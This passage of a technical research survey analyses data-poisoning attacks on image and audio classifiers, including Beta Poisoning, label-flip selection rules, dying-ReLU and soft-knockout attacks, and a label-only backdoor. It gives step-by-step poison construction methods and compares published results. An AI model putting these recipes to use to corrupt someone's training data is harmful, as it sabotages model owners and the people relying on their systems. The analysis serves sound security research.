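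Koh and colleagues also tried an attack that adds test examples with flipped labels and leaves their inputs unchanged. It picks examples that, with the false label, the clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well. At a 3% ratio, this attack raised the error on Enron by only 2 points, even though the victim used just one filter. An attacker needs to choose suitable inputs for each label as well as a good mix of labels.

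### Beta Poisoning

The simplest approach is to give all the poison the same label, as in Beta Poisoning, an attack introduced in *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021). The attacker chooses one class to attack and another as the false label, then places the poison where examples of the attacked class are most common. If the attacked class is "ship" and the false label is "frog", the poison consists of typical-looking ships labeled as frogs. The two classes then overlap, so no straight boundary can separate them.

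To measure how typical an input is, the attack uses a kernel density estimate, which is high when many examples lie nearby:

$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

Here x_p is the poisoned input, and the sum runs over the attacker's n examples of the attacked class y_t. The constant h is the average distance between pairs of these examples and sets how close an example must be to count as near. The attack makes each poison as follows:

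1. Draw a few random examples of the attacked class, called prototypes.
2. Give each prototype a random coefficient between 0 and 1, and add up the prototypes multiplied by their coefficients.
3. Bring any pixel values outside the permitted range back inside it.
4. Adjust the coefficients to raise the density, and repeat until it stops changing noticeably.

The attack needs only examples similar to the victim's training data, not the data itself or the victim's model. It also adjusts far fewer numbers than an attack that changes every pixel. Fifteen coefficients were enough for an MNIST image with 784 pixels, and 30 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values.

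In principle, the middle of the other class is a poor place to put poisoned points. In the red and blue example from the first section, Beta Poisoning would place red-labeled points at x = 1.5, on top of the blue ones. Each contributes 0.75 to the gradient at w = 0, so the attacker needs 51 of them to reverse the weight's sign, compared with 19 at x = 4. If the model had an intercept, 26 would be enough, because red labels would then outnumber the 25 blue ones at x = 1.5 and the model would predict red everywhere, misclassifying every blue point.

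Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their attack places poison far from the best positions for the two-level problem. But they found that it did about as much damage as older attacks that solve that problem approximately, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularisation. Pixel limits are probably part of the reason, since they keep the older attacks from placing poison very far out.

The comparison used linear support vector machines and logistic regression on pairs of classes, such as 4 and 0 from MNIST or frogs and ships from CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 300 or 400 clean images. The largest poison sets in the timing tests made up 20% of the combined data, which is a 25% ratio of poisoned to clean images. That is about eight times the ratio in Koh and colleagues' experiments, so the results are not directly comparable.

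Beta Poisoning's clearer advantage is speed. It made 100 poisons for a support vector machine on MNIST in about 11 seconds, compared with two to three minutes for the older attack. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it made 75 poisons in under nine seconds, while the older attack took 1.8 to 4.9 hours.

Cinà and colleagues chose the attacked class and the false label at random, so they did not test which choice does the most harm or whether using both labels would strengthen the attack. They also ran the attack on two sets of three digits, again choosing the classes at random. As the share of poison rose, accuracy fell in a similar way.

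Placing all the poison in the same dense region makes it easy to spot. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster near the average of the attacked class. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, two simple distance rules flagged every poisoned example and no clean images. However, they tuned the distance thresholds on data where they knew which examples were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

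The attack also seems to depend on the classifier being linear. Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022), in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, tried four density estimates and three distance measures. The choice of density estimate could make a large difference against linear models, but no version worked against neural networks. A neural network can probably fit the small cluster of mislabeled points without moving the rest of its boundary, which a linear model cannot do.

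## In a neural network, does poison in one class do more damage than poison in all?

An attack that ruins only one class cannot lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test set. If class k makes up a share π_k of the test inputs, and the model gets a fraction r_k of them right before the attack and r′_k after it, then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \sum_k \pi_k\,(r_k - r'_k)$$

When only accuracy on class k changes, the sum has one nonzero term, which is at most π_k r_k, the class's frequency times the clean model's accuracy on it. With ten equally common classes and a clean model that is right 96% of the time in each, misclassifying every example of one class lowers overall accuracy by 9.6 points.

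This ceiling depends on which test inputs the model gets wrong, not on how the poison is labeled. Poison with a single label could in principle cause errors in every other class. If it makes the model answer "deer" to everything, only the deer are still classified correctly, and accuracy on ten equal classes falls to 10%.

*Poisoned Acoustics* states the ceiling as a formal bound, though it uses the class's share of the training data, when the share of the test data is what counts. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings. The 48 relabeled trucks described earlier left overall accuracy unchanged at 87.6%, while relabeling 96 lowered it to 87.4% and relabeling 192 to 86.4%. The model called about 95% of test trucks cars in all three cases, so the extra flips had almost no trucks left to affect. (The counts don't quite fit together, since the paper puts the training trucks at about 182. The 48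 flips hit somewhere between 18% and 26% of the trucks.)

The first result's effect on overall accuracy is even smaller than the ceiling. Misclassifying 95.7% of the trucks should lower accuracy by about 2.6 points if the clean model classified them all correctly. Either the clean model was already mistaking many trucks for something other than cars, or the poisoned model classified more cars correctly. Cars were 84.4% of the recordings, so a gain of about three points on cars would offset the loss on trucks.

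Poisoning one class can improve accuracy on others. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 among 50 participants who trained a shared network, and had some of them relabel all their dogs as cats. When 40% did so, accuracy on dogs fell from 69.2% to zero, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%, so gains in other classes must have offset the rest. Cats probably gained the most, because with 10% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by 6.12 points on dogs and rose by 3.00 on cats, while the other eight classes together changed by 0.17.

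### Dying ReLU units

Li and colleagues, whose data-ordering attack appeared in the first section, compared poison labeled as a single digit with poison whose labels covered all ten digits. They targeted a weakness in a common type of network unit.

Each such unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When z is negative for a training example, small changes to the unit's weights leave its output at zero, so the example contributes nothing to their gradient. If z is negative for every training example, the unit's weights stop changing. Researchers call this a dying ReLU, which *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2020) defines as a unit that outputs only zero whatever the input. The unit can revive if earlier layers change what it receives. A network can spare a few units, but many dead units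 leave it with fewer to learn with.

Li and colleagues first damage their own copy of the network in one of two ways. They then use the damaged copy's gradients to make synthetic images, which they add to the training data of a fresh network.

The first attack, data ordering, chooses a short sequence of images from a pool of 5,000 ordinary training images. To fill each place, it tests every unused image by training a temporary copy of the network on the sequence so far plus that image, then keeps the image that gives the lowest sum of weights in a chosen layer. The layer's inputs are normally zero or positive, so a low sum of weights tends to make z negative. Filling 75 places takes more than 370,000 trial runs.

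Training on those 75 images damaged the network mildly. When Li and colleagues continued training it on the rest of MNIST, accuracy reached 95.27% after five passes, compared with 95.93% for training in the usual order.

The second way is soft knockout, an attack on a network's initial weights that Grosse, Trost and colleagues invented in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019). It rearranges the weights without changing their values. Suppose a layer has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two units, with the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2 divided between them.

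1. The attacker gives both negative weights to the first unit and both positive ones to the second. Their sums are −3 and 3, so they output 0 and 3.
2. In the next layer, also with weights −2, −1, 1 and 2, each unit gets a positive weight on the silent unit and a negative weight on the active one.
3. One unit computes 2×0 − 2×3 = −6 and the other 1×0 − 1×3 = −3, so both output zero.

The "soft" version uses an uneven split, so some units survive and the network can still learn something. Grosse and colleagues could limit a network to 50% accuracy on MNIST, where it would normally pass 98%. But they controlled the victim's starting weights, while Li and colleagues apply the rearrangement only to their own copy.

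### Making images from gradients

To make an image of digit c, Li and colleagues compute the gradient of real images of that digit in the damaged state, g_c. They then use gradient inversion, as Bouaziz and colleagues did, to adjust a synthetic image until its own gradient points the same way. Writing θ* for the damaged weights, ℓ for the loss and x for the synthetic image, the attack minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^*;\,x, c),\; g_c\big) + \kappa R(x)$$

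The cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction, whatever their lengths. R is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and κ sets its strength. The finished image gets the label c.

This formula does not measure harm to the victim. The reference gradient comes from real digits, and a small step against it would lower the loss on digit c. Gradient Canceling ties its poison to a bad model that training should reach, but here the victim starts from its own weights, trains on shuffled data and may never pass through the damaged state, so it is unclear why these images should stop a network from learning.

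The two networks may also have started out more alike than separate initialisation implies. Li and colleagues did initialise the victim separately, but their conference poster lists the victim's initial weights among the things the attacker knows, and the experiments used one fixed random seed.

### 200 images of one digit, 2,000 of all ten

Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST's 60,000 images, adding either 200 synthetic images with one label or 200 for each of the ten digits. The table gives approximate test accuracy after five passes through the data.

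| Labels of the poison | Images added | Data ordering | Soft knockout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison | 0 | 96% | 96% |
| Any one digit except 6 or 9 | 200 | 86–88% | 87% |
| 6 | 200 | 86–88% | 94–95% |
| 9 | 200 | near clean | near clean |
| All ten digits | 2,000 | near clean | near clean |

Taken at face value, a poison ratio of 0.33% lowered accuracy by nine or ten points, while a ratio of 3.33% barely lowered it. The larger set had as many images of each digit as each smaller set had of its one digit, so a shortage of images of any one digit does not explain its weaker effect. Images with different labels may have counteracted each other, much as positive and negative labels push a linear model's intercept in opposite directions. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the sets also differ in size.

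The runs were also still changing when they stopped. With data ordering, accuracy under the ten-digit poison started near 85% and recovered by the end of the third pass. With soft knockout, the ten-digit poison and the poison in the 9s both looked as harmful as the rest until accuracy jumped at the fourth pass. Accuracy with poisoned 6s jumped at the fifth. If training had stopped after three passes, the soft-knockout runs would not have shown poison in one digit doing more damage than poison in all ten. Other runs might also have recovered with a few more passes.

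Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with one seed, on one small network. They did not report how many units died, or what happened when they added 200 ordinary images instead of synthetic ones. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the poison rather than an unlucky training run.

### Is one digit missing?

A loss of nine or ten points is about what we would expect if a network got every image of one digit wrong. MNIST's test set has between 892 and 1,135 images of each digit, so a model with 96% accuracy on every digit would fall to between 85% and 87.4% if it stopped recognizing one of them. Most of the poisoned runs ended at 86–88%. The sudden recoveries also fit this explanation, since accuracy would jump by that much when a network learned a missing digit.

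This is my inference. The published results can't confirm it because Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and one early result doesn't fit it. With data ordering, images labeled 8 held accuracy to about 80% after the first pass, about 13 points below the clean run, and errors on a single digit couldn't account for a drop that large.

The digit the network failed to learn may not be the one on the poison's labels. Only the 9s and the ten-digit set ended near clean accuracy under both methods, and both contain images labeled 9. Perhaps the other runs all failed to learn 9, which is plausible when runs share a seed, and the extra images labeled 9 helped the network learn it. If so, the difference between poisoning one class and poisoning all comes from the presence of 9s, not from spreading the poison. A table of accuracy by digit would show whether this is right.

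### Pushing predictions into one class

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) measured how poisoning affects individual classes. They designed one attack that pushes predictions into a chosen class and another that pushes them out of a chosen class.

To push predictions into "deer", the first attack starts with an image of something else, say a frog. It adjusts the pixels to raise the clean model's score for "frog" and lower its score for "deer", then labels the result "deer":

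$$x_p = x - \delta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,[\,f_{\text{deer}}(x) - f_{\text{frog}}(x)\,]\big)$$

Here f is the model's raw score for a class and δ is the step size. The attacker can repeat the step. The result is an image of an exaggerated frog with a false label. Zhao and Lao reasoned that the model would have to move its decision boundary a long way to fit such an image.

Their most dramatic results come from retraining a finished model on a single poisoned image. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.87% to 6.73%, and the model assigned 85.60% of images from other classes to the chosen class. But the poison share in that retraining was 100%, so there were no clean images to counteract the change.

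They also took a network with a test error of about 19% and retrained it on small sets of CIFAR-10 images mixed with poison. The poison examples came from all classes and shared one label. The table shows test error after retraining.

| Poison share | 100 images in total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000, labels changed but not pixels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 36.4% | 19.7% |
| 30% | 19.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 23.1% |
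| 50% | 22.3% | 70.2% | 55.4% | 30.1% |

The effect on the smallest set may have been weak because the network updated its weights fewer times. It made 20 passes in batches of up to 128 images, so it made 20 updates for 100 images, 80 for 500 and 160 for 1,000. This does not explain why 500 images did more damage than 1,000 at the higher shares.

The choice of label mattered less than the method. In single-image tests with different labels on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Lao's attack gave an average error of 78.87%, against 27.44% for changing the label alone. The starting image made some difference. On MNIST, an altered 1 labeled "4" gave an error of 71.11%, and an altered 6 with the same label gave 85.50%. Some classes were also less affected than others. When the label was "airplane", the classifier mistook few automobiles or ships for airplanes.

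### Pushing predictions out of one class

To confine the damage to a single class, Zhao and Lao had to use poison from every class, because poison from one class also shifted predictions for others. To attack trucks, they take equal numbers of images from all ten classes. They alter the trucks as before and label them "airplane". The other images keep their correct labels, but the attack exaggerates their own features to keep predictions for those classes from shifting.

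The next table is for 1,000 retraining images, half of them poisoned. I calculated the last column from the class figures, treating all classes as equally common.

| Attack | Points lost on trucks | Largest loss on another class | Average over all classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relabel only the trucks | 8.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Relabel all the poison as airplanes | 18.4 | 32.7 | 14–15 |
| Zhao and Lao's attack | 51.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

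(The second average is a range because the paper gives two different figures for airplanes.)

Zhao and Lao's attack does by far the most harm to trucks, but crude relabeling lowers overall accuracy more than twice as much because it also damages eight other classes. The crude attack, however, uses about 450 false labels, while the attack on trucks uses about 50. Errors in a single class can lower overall accuracy much less on ImageNet, where each class is a thousandth of the test set. Adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones lowered accuracy on the chosen class by 62 points, which is only 0.06 points of overall accuracy.

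### False labels at equal budgets

Research on accidental labeling errors has made fairer comparisons. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of MNIST's labels in two ways. When they scattered the false labels at random, a network still reached nearly 100% accuracy. When they instead picked a cluster of similar images in each class and gave the whole cluster one wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%.

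They explain this by treating the network as if it tends to give a new image the most common label among similar training images. Wrong labels rarely outnumber correct ones among those images unless the errors are clustered, in which case the network mislabels new images that resemble the cluster.

The destination of the false labels matters for the same reason. Suppose a fraction e of a class's labels are wrong, divided evenly among s other labels. The true label stays the most common as long as

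$$1 - e > \frac{e}{s}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

With ten classes, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 90% if each class's errors are spread over all nine wrong labels, and 50% if they all go to one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues derived this limit in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) and tested it on CIFAR-10 with training methods designed to tolerate false labels. With 40% of labels wrong, one method scored 83.39% when each class's errors went to a single label and 86.66% when they went to five. With 60% wrong, it scored 21.74% and 81.73%.

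The voting rule tentatively implies that flipped labels do more damage when they are concentrated among similar images, whether those images are in one class or spread across all of them. A class is one large group of similar images. With ten equal classes, relabeling just over half of one class takes about 5% of all labels and lowers accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Scattering the same flips evenly over every class would barely lower it. But an attacker could also choose small clusters of similar images in all ten classes and relabel just over half of each, which would lower accuracy by about the same ten points.

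The rule is only rough, since the truck class collapsed after losing no more than about a quarter of its labels. But it fits an experiment in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), in which 35% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, were wrong. Accuracy was 89% when the errors were uniform, 89% when they depended only on the class, and 83% when they were concentrated among similar images. It was lowest, at 76%, when the errors were near the boundaries between classes.

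*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) tested a backdoor attack that relabeled CIFAR-10 images as deer, taking them either from trucks alone or from all nine other classes. With 500 images relabeled, the trigger worked 87.2% of the time in the truck-only attack and 58.1% in the nine-class attack, though the latter had to work on images of all nine classes. Accuracy on ordinary images differed by less than 0.3 percentage points between the two attacks at every number of relabeled images tested from 150 to 1,500. Neither attack was meant to reduce ordinary accuracy, so one that was might give a different result.

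### The missing comparison

For added poison, the simplest useful experiment would complete the design that Li and colleagues began:

| | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 images in total | tested | 20 per digit, not tested |
| 2,000 images in total | not tested | tested |

Comparing across a row would show the effect of spreading the poison, and comparing down a column would show the effect of adding more. The one-label runs should cover every digit, because a result for 9 alone would have been misleading here. Every condition needs a control with the same number of ordinary images and labels.

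Each cell needs repeated runs with different starting weights, trained until accuracy stops changing. The results should include accuracy for each digit and the number of dead units. If one-label poison does more damage only by making the network misclassify a single digit, its advantage can't exceed about ten percentage points however much poison the attacker adds, and ten-label poison could overtake it at a larger budget. That limit does not apply if one-label poison also causes errors in the other nine digits.

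## Which measurements of a clean model guide the choice of size and labels?

Before making any poison, an attacker can train a clean model and measure it. Some of these measurements help the attacker choose which examples to poison and which false labels to give them, but they offer much less guidance on the number of poisons. The reachability threshold τ gives a minimum number for one set of target weights, but no published experiment appears to show that any other measurement predicts how many poisons a given accuracy drop will take.

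### Influence on the test loss

The influence of a training example is an estimate of how much the test loss would change if that example counted for slightly more in training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from robust statistics:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z at the trained weights, and ∇L_test is the gradient of the test loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction. Adding one copy of z to n training examples changes the test loss by about I(z)/n, which the attacker can calculate without retraining.

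The formula also covers label flips. The attacker subtracts the influence of the example with its true label from its influence with the false one. For logistic regression with labels y = ±1, this simplifies to

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\frac{y}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

where y is the true label. The model's confidence has dropped out. If the model gives the true label a probability of 90%, the false label adds a gradient with a weight of 0.9 and removing the true label takes away one with a weight of 0.1. At 60%, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is again 1. Two examples that the model classifies with equal confidence can therefore differ greatly in the harm that flipping them would do.

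Koh and Liang checked the estimate for removing single examples, but not for changing labels. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST images, picked a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. Removing each one and retraining changed that test image's loss by almost exactly the predicted amount. For a small convolutional network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

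They also used influence to design tiny pixel changes to training images of dogs and fish, for a network whose last layer alone was retrained, on 1,800 photographs. When they attacked each of 591 test images separately, changing one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of them. Altering a single training image also flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and was the one the model classified with the least confidence.

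Adding up influence scores until they reach the desired rise in loss can give a poor estimate of how many poisons are needed, because each score assumes that the weights barely move. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group of examples can move the weights a long way. Their second-order correction improved the estimates for linear models. In the red and blue example from the first section, eighteen poisons cause no errors and the nineteenth makes the model misclassify everything, so multiplying the effect of the first poison cannot predict the jump.

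The influence attack of Koh and colleagues avoids this problem by retraining and recalculating in every round, though it must fix the labels beforehand. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a newer method, which differentiates through the whole training process, outperforms earlier accuracy-degrading attacks by an order of magnitude. Neither method relies on a single measurement of a clean model.

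### Choosing label flips from the gradient

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a rule for choosing which examples to flip and which new labels to give them. In its setting, many workers train a shared classifier, and a server averages their gradients in each round. A malicious worker handles a fraction k of the batch and may flip a fraction b of those labels, so it flips at most a fraction kb of the batch's labels.

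For softmax regression, the multi-class form of logistic regression, the clean gradient has one row g_c for each class c. If the inner product of g_c with an input x is positive, the next clean training step will lower that input's score for class c. If it is negative, the step will raise the score. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. For each example under the worker's control, find the class c* with the largest inner product ⟨g_c, x⟩.
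2. Calculate Γ = ⟨g_c*, x⟩ − ⟨g_y, x⟩, where y is the true label.
3. Relabel the examples with the largest positive Γ as their own c*, until the budget runs out.

Suppose that for an image of a 4, the inner product is −0.3 for class 4 and 0.2 for class 9, the highest of the ten classes. Further clean training would make the model more likely to answer "4" and less likely to answer "9". Relabeling the image as 9 opposes both changes, and its score is Γ = 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images first, so this image comes before one with a score of 0.1. These choices determine the class composition of the poison without a grid search.

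El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that, for softmax regression with averaged gradients, this rule minimises the inner product between the poisoned and clean gradients in a given round. Minimising it is a proxy for the attacker's aim, since the choice that most obstructs training in one round may not produce the worst final model.

They compared the rule with random flips at the same k and b on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training for 200 passes and averaging six runs. The rule's flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones, for both softmax regression and a small neural network. They plot the results as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

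On MNIST images of two digits, flipping the same share of a batch (kb) usually did more harm when the attacker could choose from more of the batch (a larger k) than when it flipped more of the examples available to it (a larger b). For example, an attacker can flip 5% of a batch by choosing from half of it (k = 0.5, b = 0.1) or by flipping everything in a twentieth of it (k = 0.05, b = 1). The second option leaves almost no choice of examples, so a good score for choosing them helps little.

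The attacker in these experiments reads the current weights and can choose new flips in every round, much like the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work. A finished clean model would not give the same information, because once training has converged, the average clean gradient is close to zero, and so is every Γ calculated from it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe another version that replaces the clean gradient with the difference between target weights and current weights. That difference does not vanish at the end of training, so it could be used to rank flips just once, but their experiments use the version with the clean gradient.

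### Margins

A simpler rule is to flip labels according to each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the clean model's boundary. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, posted in 2022 but older) tested this rule. The study trained support vector machines on 500 examples from each of five datasets and flipped the labels farthest from the boundary, those nearest to it, or a random selection.

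With 20% of labels flipped, these three rules barely reached an error rate of 30%. Four attacks that searched for a good combination of flips came close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Flipping the farthest examples worked fairly well against linear machines but not against machines with a radial basis function kernel, which have curved boundaries. With that kernel, each training example mainly affects predictions nearby, so a false label far from the boundary may not move it.

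One of the four better attacks does use the margin. The attacker draws a random boundary, then favors flipping examples that the clean model classifies confidently and examples that lie on the correct side of the random boundary. The flips all push training away from that boundary, so they reinforce each other. The attacker repeats this with many random boundaries and keeps the set of flips that turns the trained boundary furthest. Since the margin alone did much worse, how the flips combine seems to matter more than the margin of each flipped example.

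The rule may even reverse for neural networks. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment from the previous section, false labels on examples near the boundaries between classes did the most harm.

### Confusion between classes

In their federated experiments, Tolpegin and colleagues tested whether relabeling one class as another, such as dogs as cats, damages a model more easily when the clean model already often mistakes the first class for the second. For each of two datasets, they chose one pair of classes that the clean model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between.

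The table shows how many of 1,000 test images of the first class the clean model misclassified as the second. The next two columns show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when 10% of participants relabeled the first class as the second. The last column combines those changes, counting each class as a tenth of the test set.

| Dataset | Relabeling | Clean mistakes | Loss on first class | Gain on second class | Net loss in overall accuracy |
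|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane as bird | 16 | 6.28 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| | Automobile as truck | 56 | 6.22 | 2.28 | 0.39 |
| | Dog as cat | 200 | 6.12 | 3.00 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trouser as dress | 18 | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Coat as shirt | 51 | 9.96 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| | Shirt as T-shirt | 118 | 8.87 | 2.59 | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10, the first class in each pair lost about the same amount, although the clean model confused dogs with cats more than twelve times as often as airplanes with birds. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that more confusion in the clean model does not necessarily go with a more effective attack. At larger budgets, their comparison is slightly skewed because dogs had only 69.2 points to lose, while airplanes lost 73 when 40% of participants were malicious.

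The gains on the second class follow a clearer pattern, as they were larger in both datasets when the clean model confused the pair more often. Training on dogs labeled as cats probably makes the model answer "cat" in doubtful cases, which corrects some cats that it used to call dogs. These gains offset part of the damage to overall accuracy, so an attacker who wants to lower it might do better with pairs the model rarely confuses. Such a pair did the most harm on CIFAR-10 but the least on Fashion-MNIST, and six pairs are too few to support a rule.

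*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes two other ways to choose a false label. One is to use the class whose average position in the model's feature space is closest to that of the attacked class, since similar features should make the false label easier to learn. The other is to use the label that produces the smallest gradient. Both methods would probably pick a class that the model already tends to confuse with the attacked class, so they may suit an attack on one class better than an attack on overall accuracy.

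### The weight-sum score

The sum of a layer's weights, which Li and colleagues used to drive ReLU units toward inactivity, is easy to calculate but only a crude guide to how many units are dead. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs, both equal to 1. If one unit has weights of −5 and −5 and the other has 1 and 1, the sum is −8 and only the first unit is inactive. If all four weights are −1, the sum is higher, at −4, yet both units are inactive. The sum also leaves out the constant that each unit adds to its weighted inputs.

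Li and colleagues used the score only to build their attacks. When they placed 20, 50, 75 or 100 chosen images first, final accuracy fell by 0.54, 0.26, 0.66 and 0.89 points, in one run each. They do not report the weight sums for these runs, so the results cannot show whether a lower sum goes with a larger drop in accuracy.

Their poisoning results also can't link the score to the number of poisons, because every one-digit set contained 200 images. A test would need clean networks with different weight sums, each trained with increasing amounts of the same poison. If the score predicts the number needed, networks with lower sums should fail with fewer poisons.

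### How steadily the model classifies an input

Xu and colleagues measure the clean model's behaviour on a test input and use it to predict how easily an attacker could make the model give that input a wrong label of the attacker's choice. These are targeted attacks, so the results do not directly concern overall accuracy.

Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They train a clean model M times from different starting weights, check its prediction for the input after each of N passes, and count how often it is right:

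$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M \times N}$$

The CIFAR-10 measurement used 100 training runs of 40 passes each, which gave 4,000 checks per image. A related measure, the dominant prediction score (DPS), is the share of checks in which the model gave its most common answer, whether or not that answer was right, so it works for inputs whose true label is unknown.

The main experiment used the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady test images of each CIFAR-10 class, as measured by EPA. Combining each image with all nine wrong labels and eight sets of starting weights gave 72,000 attacks on a ResNet-18. Each attack used gradient matching to slightly perturb 1% of the training images, which kept their correct labels. The first row below comes from this experiment. The other rows come from smaller tests, and the last two rows use a pretrained network with a new final layer.

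| Images attacked | Attack | Images perturbed | Success on steady images | Success on unsteady images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airplanes | Gradient matching | 1% | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Dogs | Gradient matching | 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Dogs | Gradient matching | 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Dogs | Gradient matching | 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| All classes, pretrained network | Feature collision | 1% | 1.2% | 28.4% |
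| All classes, pretrained network | Bullseye polytope | 1% | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The results for dogs suggest that steady images take more poison, but more poison may not be enough. In a separate test with ten steady and ten unsteady images, increasing the budget from 1% to 5% raised success on the steady images only from 64% to 73%. On the unsteady images, a budget of 0.1% achieved 70%.

The model's final confidence was no substitute for EPA. In attacks that tried to turn airplanes into birds, Xu and colleagues compared steady images with less steady ones that the model eventually classified with high confidence. Average confidence was 99.85% for the steady images and 99.99% for the less steady ones, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time for the steady images and 91% for the less steady ones.

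EPA separates extreme cases much better than ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test gradient matching succeeded more often against the steadiest images (66% of attempts) than against the least steady (25%). Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for predictions to follow a clear pattern during training.

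### The gradient step to another class

EPA gives the same answer whichever wrong label the attacker wants. For the choice of label, Xu and colleagues define a "poisoning distance", δ. Take the gradient g of the loss on the test input x when its label is the wrong class y_p. Then find the smallest step against that gradient that makes the clean model predict y_p:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

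Here w_c are the clean weights and η is the size of the step. A binary search finds δ for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 image in 1.3 seconds, without any poison or training. Strictly, δ is a multiplier rather than a distance, because the weights move by δ times the length of g. An input with a steep gradient can therefore have a small δ even when the weights have to move far.

Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of ten classes. In eight classes, average δ was lower for the easiest label, as was average τ. For ships, the easiest label had an average success rate of 93% and a δ of 0.085, while the hardest had 67% and 0.119. Within each group, δ varied by about 0.03 between individual images, so it is more useful for comparing averages than for predicting a single attack.

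Xu and colleagues also use the weights at the end of the step as target parameters and calculate τ, a lower bound on the poisoning budget needed to reach them. Average τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data, well below the 1% the attacks used, but success in these groups still ranged from 57% to 99%. A budget several times larger than τ therefore did not guarantee success. An attack might also succeed with less poison than τ, because other weights could misclassify the same input.

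### From single inputs to overall accuracy

Success rates for single inputs cannot be added up to estimate a drop in overall accuracy. Each attack in the main experiment used 500 perturbed images to change one prediction. Lowering accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images takes 1,000 new errors. Causing each error with separate poison would take 500,000 images, ten times the size of the training set. An availability attack therefore needs poison that causes many errors at once.

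The easiest inputs to attack may be useless for lowering accuracy, because the clean model may already misclassify them. One car in Xu and colleagues' examples had an EPA of 0.0275, and attacks on it succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the clean model almost always misclassified it anyway. An availability attacker would gain more from inputs whose predicted class changes during training but ends up correct. The tests on pretrained networks included only images that every clean run classified correctly at the end, and among these, the ones with unsteady predictions during training were also much easier to attack.

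This suggests that a weak availability attack would first make the model lose its unsteady correct predictions, and that the number of these predictions might indicate how far accuracy could fall before an attacker needed much more poison. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so by ranking test images by EPA, running an attack such as Gradient Canceling at several poison ratios and recording which images the model gets wrong at each.

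A clean model's accuracy on each class can support opposite choices of which class to attack. Xu and colleagues found that images from some classes were generally easier to attack, including cats and dogs, which the clean model classified correctly only 82.66% and 85.73% of the time. But a class with high clean accuracy has more correct predictions that an attack could turn into errors. A brief literature search found no experiment that used either accuracy by class or a confusion matrix to choose the poison for an attack on overall accuracy. For the confusion matrix, the closest was Tolpegin and colleagues' test, which targeted single classes.

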